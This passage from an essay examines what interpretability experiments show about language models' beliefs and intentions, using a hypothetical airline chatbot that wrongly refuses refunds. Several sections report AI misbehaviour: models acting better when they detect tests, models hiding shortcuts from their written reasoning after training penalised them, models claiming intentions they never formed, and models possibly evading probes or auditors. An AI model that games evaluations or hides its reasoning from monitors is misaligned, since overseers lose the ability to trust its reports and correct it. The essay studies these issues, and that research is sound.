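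Another experiment concerned intention more directly. The researchers inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But when the researchers had also planted the concept of bread in the activations preceding the word, the model more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. It also claimed an intention it had never formed, so a report can draw on a real internal state and still be false.

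Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested a different kind of self-report. After seeing some examples, models could often predict the strength of their own competing answers better than chance. This might show only that a model can judge from a question which answer will be strong. Better evidence is that the models' predictions also changed when the researchers amplified one of the answers.

### Turning down the suspicion of a test

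Evaluators want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. In 2025 Tim Hua and his colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently when tested. They first trained it on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes in code about the kind of data a program is handling) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The documents also described a cue that always indicated a test. The researchers then trained the model further to behave as the documents described.

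They then computed a steering vector from the original model, before this training, by comparing its activations on prompts describing a test with those on prompts describing ordinary use. Adding the vector made the trained model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. The original model had no habit of adding type hints during tests, so the vector couldn't have been specific to that habit. It seems to have acted on something more general that the trained model used to tell the two situations apart.

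Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a similar experiment, done before the model's release. The researchers found features that were more active in artificial test scenarios than in realistic ones. When they suppressed these features, the model expressed less suspicion that it was being tested, and in some tests it behaved worse. The model seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

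But the features might represent something other than "this is a test", such as that a story is implausible, that somebody is trying to trick the model, or that the text resembles published evaluations. Changing any of these representations could also make the model more or less cautious. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by using tests that look realistic and real requests that look contrived.

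Even if researchers found a state that meant exactly "this is a test", the state alone wouldn't show that the model knew it was being tested, because the same state could be active when a real user asks an odd question. An evaluator who finds this state during a test can say that the model has recognised the test because she also knows that one is under way. Similarly, in the planting experiments, the researchers could tell that a report was correct only because they had planted the concept themselves.

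### Several explanations for one network

A network can have more than one correct description, which limits what interventions can settle. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and his colleagues checked for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It can also check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and return 1 if either check succeeds. The two methods always give the same answer but use different steps.

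The researchers found 85 different parts of the network that could each reproduce its answers perfectly, and on average more than 500 ways to interpret the steps in each. They also started with possible methods and looked for internal states that matched the steps of each one. Several incompatible methods passed the intervention tests that researchers use on larger models.

Denis Sutter and his colleagues proved a more general result in the same year. Researchers often say that a network carries out an algorithm if they can match its inner states to the algorithm's steps so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step. Sutter and his colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be. They confirmed this with language models that had random weights and couldn't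 complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A sufficiently flexible matching still fitted these models perfectly to an algorithm that completes such sentences correctly.

The matching had performed the computation itself, as the flexible Othello probe did when it turned "mine" and "yours" into colours. One remedy is to allow only simple matchings, but Sutter and his colleagues argue that this assumes models store information in a simple form, which interventions alone can't establish.

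The structure of transformers gives some independent support for the assumption. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so information that a weighted sum can extract is easily available to the rest of the network. Heemskerk similarly argued that we should credit neurons only with information that the rest of the brain can extract. This favours the view that the Othello model represents discs as "mine" rather than "black". It doesn't rule out more complicated forms of storage, because the layers also do things that a weighted sum can't.

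With that restriction, a state's causal role greatly narrows what it could represent. The experiments with Dallas rule out the idea that the "Texas" features merely represent capitals, or cities in general. Ma and Rui's patching experiments rule out a plan at the line break in the Qwen and Llama models, even though a probe can detect the rhyme there. If training also gives such states functions, as Beckmann and Queloz suggest, then a model that uses its concept of the Golden Gate Bridge to describe its own body has made a mistake.

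Which interpretations of an internal state remain possible depends on which experiments researchers think of doing. In the prompt about Dallas, an internal state that represented "the state whose capital is Austin" would have had the same effects as one that represented Texas. A prompt about the largest city in Texas or its border with Mexico could help distinguish them, because an internal state that held only the name of the capital would not help the model answer. But no prompt could distinguish two contents that would make the model behave the same way in every situation.

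## What such findings support on rival accounts of belief and intention

Suppose that an airline's chatbot sometimes tells passengers they can't have a refund when the airline's own rules entitle them to one. Researchers with access to the model behind it find a direction in its activations that predicts these false answers. If the activations lie far along this direction just before the model replies, the reply usually turns out to be a wrongful refusal. The researchers then remove the direction while the model runs. If h is the list of activations and d is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, they replace h with

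h′ = h − (h · d) d

This changes only how far the activations lie along d. The wrongful refusals stop, and the model tells these passengers they can have their money.

At least three explanations fit the finding. The chatbot may be lying, as a newspaper would probably report, because it knows that the passengers are entitled to refunds and refuses them to save the airline money. It may have learned two versions of the rules, and the direction may bring up the outdated one, in which case the refusals are honest mistakes. Or it may refuse out of habit, because it learned from thousands of customer-service refusals. Which explanation the finding supports depends partly on what it takes to believe or intend something.

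### An inner state with the right content

For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, the model believes that a passenger is entitled to a refund if some state inside it represents this and plays the causal role of a belief, so they would want to know what the direction represents. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The state should carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and have relations to other states that mirror relations among the things represented. Evolution or some similar process should also have selected it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have states that meet all five conditions.

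The hypothetical direction carries information about which replies will be false, and removing it changes the replies. Nobody has yet shown that the model reasons with it. If the direction represents that a passenger isn't entitled to a refund, the model should also leave that passenger out when estimating how much the airline owes.

The condition about mirroring is harder to apply to a single direction. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples pairing names for shades of red with their numerical colour codes. It could then also match names for shades of blue with their codes, which suggests that its representations of colours were related to one another much as the colours are. To look for something similar in the chatbot, researchers would need to find related states, such as ones for vouchers and partial refunds.

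Training adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces its errors, whereas natural selection works on random mutations. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes can give a state a function.

A state can also be active whenever a model does something, yet not represent what the model is doing. Chalmers makes this point about a "sycophancy" feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active when the model flatters people, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. The direction in the airline's model might likewise be part of how the model refuses refunds rather than a thought about refunds.

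### A log of thoughts

Chalmers calls the attempt to work out a system's attitudes from its mechanisms and behaviour "propositional interpretability". He challenges researchers to achieve thought logging, which means building a program that lists an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move.

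Two logs for the airline's chatbot could end with the same refusal. One might contain the judgement that the passenger is entitled to a refund, the goal of saving money, and the judgement that the passenger will give up if refused. The other might contain only the judgement that the passenger isn't entitled to anything and the goal of answering correctly.

To choose between them, researchers need a theory of when a state has a particular content, which philosophers call psychosemantics. Chalmers explains that most such theories rely on information, use or both. A neuron represents vertical edges under an information principle if it responds to them in the right conditions. A use principle concerns what a state leads to. For example, a system wants an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

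Probes mostly provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. The researchers in the airline case have some evidence of both kinds, but only about the final reply. They don't know what in a passenger's message makes the activations move along the direction, or what else in the model depends on that direction. Chalmers thinks someone could work out the model's attitudes from a complete theory, a complete description of its computations and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Nobody has such a theory, and he expects the project to take decades.

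Existing methods give only small parts of a log. In 2022 Kevin Meng and his colleagues found the activations that mattered most when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then edited the model so that it completed the sentence with "Rome", and its output began to include advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when later researchers prompted the edited model with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower, although someone who believed the tower was there presumably would.

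In 2024 Jiahai Feng and his colleagues trained one probe to find people's names, another to find countries, and a third to match them. They could then tell that the model represented Greg as living in Italy, not just that it was processing "Greg" and "Italy". These methods apply to something like belief, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. The airline's researchers need to find a goal before they can say that the model was lying to save money.

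He also suggests that researchers can use less demanding notions of belief and desire to avoid arguing over whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. The chatbot could easily have the goal of saving money in the same sense. But nobody would accuse a thermostat of dishonesty, so a log of this kind wouldn't justify the newspaper's report.

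Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes another modest attribution, tacit knowledge, which she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, if both rules sort every picture the same way. An old-fashioned expert system looks up a rule that somebody wrote into it. Tacit knowledge falls between merely conforming to a rule and looking one up. A network with tacit knowledge of a rule contains no written version of it, but the rule describes a structure inside the network that guides what it does. If one direction produced the wrongful refusals in many different kinds of case, researchers could reasonably say that the chatbot had tacit knowledge of a rule for refusing. This attribution is compatible with all three stories, including habit.

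### Making sense of everything it does

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole, and they don't require any particular state inside the model. Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter has to assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true, because otherwise she couldn't begin to work out what the speaker's words mean. Daniel Dennett said that we take the "intentional stance" towards a chess program when we predict its next move by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do. He held that a system we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs.

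Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. A woman who takes an umbrella probably believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, but she might instead expect sunshine and want shade. A single refusal by the chatbot also fits many combinations of belief and desire, so interpretationists would want to see what else it does. The direction is useful to them only if it helps them predict the model's behaviour in situations they haven't observed. They may also object that removing the direction shows how an altered model behaves, when their question was about the original.

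Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models do enough to have beliefs and desires of this kind. They argue that producing only text need not be too little, because a person who could act only by typing would still want things. They also cite research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the player receiving offers when it had previously made them.

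Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But users set their goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one, though some products now keep notes between sessions. Training may also have given them loosely connected habits instead of coherent aims.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can change how a model behaves, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. One reply is that each conversation involves a different agent, so one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing its user, and that its inconsistent answers are signs that it sometimes lies.

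The second reply needs independent support, because anyone could use it to explain away any inconsistency. If the chatbot told one passenger that the rules allowed a refund and another that they didn't, an interpretationist could say that it had lied to one of them, or that it had no settled view. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find such questions easier, since researchers can examine everything inside a model. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

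### The feather and the electric fish

Friedman and Duede doubt that complete access to a model's insides is either necessary or sufficient for discovering its desires. They put behaviour first, following a 2017 article in which John Krakauer and four colleagues criticised neuroscientists for studying circuits of neurons without paying enough attention to what animals do with them. Krakauer and his colleagues doubted that anyone who studied only an ostrich feather would discover that flight exists.

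Their more detailed example concerns fish that surround themselves with a weak electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in it. When two of these fish meet, each changes its signal to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such broad signals mostly resembled communication, whereas prey produced small, local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Williams and colleagues similarly advise AI researchers to study a model's odd failures, because these can suggest which mechanism to look for.

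For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and instructions, the user's messages, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. They should look for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. In the airline case, a few changes of setting would help considerably to distinguish the three stories.

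| Change of setting | Lying to save the airline money | Mistaken about the rules | Refusing out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline accountant asks which claims are valid | Counts this one as valid | Counts it as invalid | Probably counts it as valid |
| A government fund will pay for all refunds | Grants the refund | Refuses | Refuses |
| The passenger pastes in the current rules | Looks for another reason to refuse | Grants the refund | Probably refuses again |

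These tests don't involve looking inside the model, and together they would show more about its reasons than the direction does. Friedman and Duede would add that the airline can act on the results without deciding whether the model has beliefs. They cite a study in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the models' stated opinions and their choices shifted after they read about the subject or debated it. A developer who learns this has reason to monitor long conversations, regardless of what the models believed.

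Friedman and Duede accept that researchers who take this approach can't assume that behaviour in one setting will continue in another, and they regard this caution as a virtue. It is also a drawback, because passengers will write to the chatbot in circumstances that nobody has tested. The airline has more reason to expect the same behaviour there if it knows what produces the behaviour in the tested cases.

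### When good behaviour has several possible causes

Beckmann and Queloz argue that even broadly successful behaviour can't show whether a model relies on a few general principles or on many shortcuts. They retell a story by Kenneth Li, who led the Othello study, about a crow that overhears two friends calling out their moves as they play and begins to call out legal moves too. The friends could suppose it is repeating sounds it has heard, until they find seeds on its perch arranged like the discs on their board.

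But Beckmann and Queloz think researchers need a theory of what understanding is before they can recognise a mechanism as evidence of it. On their theory, understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. A model can do this by bringing many descriptions of one thing under a single concept, by linking concepts into facts, or by finding a principle that explains many facts. Such a theory gives the same kind of help that Chalmers wants from psychosemantics.

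On such a theory, the model's behaviour after the direction is removed may be the most informative part of the airline finding. The researchers would have to check whether it still refuses passengers who have no right to a refund. If it agreed to every request, the wrongful refusals would stop, but the model might never have known the rules. If it sorted valid claims from invalid ones, including unusual claims it hadn't encountered before, it had understood the rules all along, and something had kept that understanding from determining its replies.

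Researchers have found something similar in logic. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one with the same form about apples and fruit. Part of the network handles the logical form correctly, but other parts respond to how plausible the sentences are and can outweigh it. A behaviour-first researcher could discover the failure by testing absurd examples, but would need to look inside the model to find out whether it lacked the ability or had it and didn't use it.

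The evidence also limits what researchers can conclude about the model as a whole. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92 while another computes the last digit, 5. Together they produce 95. If the chatbot works this way, one mechanism might assess claims correctly while another pushes it to refuse. It may then be misleading to say that the model either believed the passengers or didn't.

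### Answers that training has made misleading

Training gives a more practical reason not to rely on a model's behaviour. Developers reward some outputs and penalise others, so a model can learn to produce reassuring outputs without changing in the way the developers wanted.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers observes that this text could serve as a ready-made thought log because it is already in ordinary sentences, but that it often misdescribes how the model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's October 2026 report on one of its language models, describes how training can make this worse. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose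 from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning alone would have overestimated how much the penalty had helped. Google cites this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The airline could make the same mistake. If it penalised the chatbot for every wrongful refusal its auditors found, the model might learn either the refund rules or how to recognise auditors. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly only during them. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads, the kind of change of setting that Friedman and Duede recommend. Such tests are harder to design for language models, which often detect signs of testing.

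Google's example also provides some support for studying behaviour. Nobody could count the shortcuts missing from the model's reasoning just by reading that reasoning, so Google must have recognised them another way, presumably from what the model did.

Internal evidence has an advantage over answers and written reasoning only while developers don't train on it. If the airline penalised the model whenever its activations lay far along the refusal direction, training might stop the wrongful refusals. Or it might instead move the same process to a different direction, where the probe wouldn't detect it. Chalmers expects that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade thought logging.

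An interpretationist can accept all of this. She holds that a system's beliefs depend on everything it is disposed to do, including when nobody is watching. An evaluator sees only a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of that. So the possibility of misleading behaviour is a reason to collect internal evidence, but not to think that a belief is an inner state.

### Who refused the refund

Suppose the airline has instructed its model to play Skye, a cheerful and loyal employee. Researchers found the direction in the network, but a passenger would say that Skye refused the refund. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to ask about representation in the network and about action in the chatbot that developers build from it. The chatbot's actions may not match what the network represents, because the network could represent both that the passenger is entitled to a refund and that someone like Skye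 would refuse it. Similarly, a novelist who writes a murderer's denial knows the character is guilty, but she isn't lying. If each conversation creates a new agent, there may be thousands of Skyes, all depending on the same weights.

Saying that the direction itself lied would be no better. Even someone who rejects Bennett and Hacker's rule against applying psychological words to parts would have to explain how a direction could address a passenger.

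Passengers who consult an airline's chatbot think they are getting information from the airline, whereas a novelist's readers know they are reading fiction. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal didn't need to decide what the chatbot believed, because it found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate.

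The choice of subject also affects what counts as a mistake. The refusals are wrong by the airline's published rules, but Skye may be performing perfectly if the standard is staying in character. Beckmann and Queloz describe two views of where such standards come from. On one view, it is enough that other people can assess how a model applies its concepts. On the other, the standards come from the functions that training gives the model's internal states.

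On the second view, the direction's history matters. If people rating the model's replies for the airline preferred refusals, training may have selected the direction because it produced them. Producing refusals would then be the direction's function, and removing the direction would break something that worked. The passengers would still be entitled to their money under the rules, however the model was trained.

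### Prediction without attribution

The airline could use the direction as an alarm and have the software send a conversation to a person whenever the activations lay far enough along it. For this to work, the direction only has to keep predicting wrongful refusals among real passengers. If the airline removed the direction instead, it would need to know that this prevented wrongful refusals without causing other errors. The airline would not have to decide in either case whether the model was lying, mistaken or refusing out of habit.

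Evidence from behaviour can be useful in the same way. Friedman and Duede cite research finding that the false answers language models make up tend to read more like stories than their other answers. A company could therefore run an extra check on unusually story-like answers without a theory of what the model believed when it wrote them.

Williams and colleagues discuss a definition of deception that doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, under which a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers that users predictably misunderstand. They object that researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's internal states are assuming a richer definition, under which those states matter. They are right if the researchers want to show that a model is lying in the ordinary sense. But an internal state can predict misleading answers even if it isn't part of what makes them deceptive,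 as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

Prediction alone doesn't tell a developer what to change. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that conceal information. One hides from regulators a model's ability to write malicious software, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and the third sends a user who describes chest pain to emergency care without offering a diagnosis. An alarm for concealment might go off for all three, but a developer would want to remove only the first. She can tell them apart by what they conceal and whom this harms or protects, and may not need to know what the model intended.

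Claims about belief and intention become more useful for predicting what a model will do in a new kind of situation. If the airline's model refuses refunds to save money, it may also mislead passengers about compensation for lost luggage, but there is no reason to expect this if it has only learned an old version of the refund rules. The airline can test this by asking the model about luggage. Chalmers accepts that a description of the model's computations will often predict its behaviour better than such claims do, but says that the description may be too complicated for people to follow and may miss what different cases have in common.

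Other questions, such as whether the model lied or whether anyone can wrong it, do require an answer about its attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important view, to harm someone is to frustrate their desires, though a being may also need to be conscious for this to matter. On that view, whether the researchers harmed the model by removing the direction would depend partly on whether it had really wanted to save the airline money.
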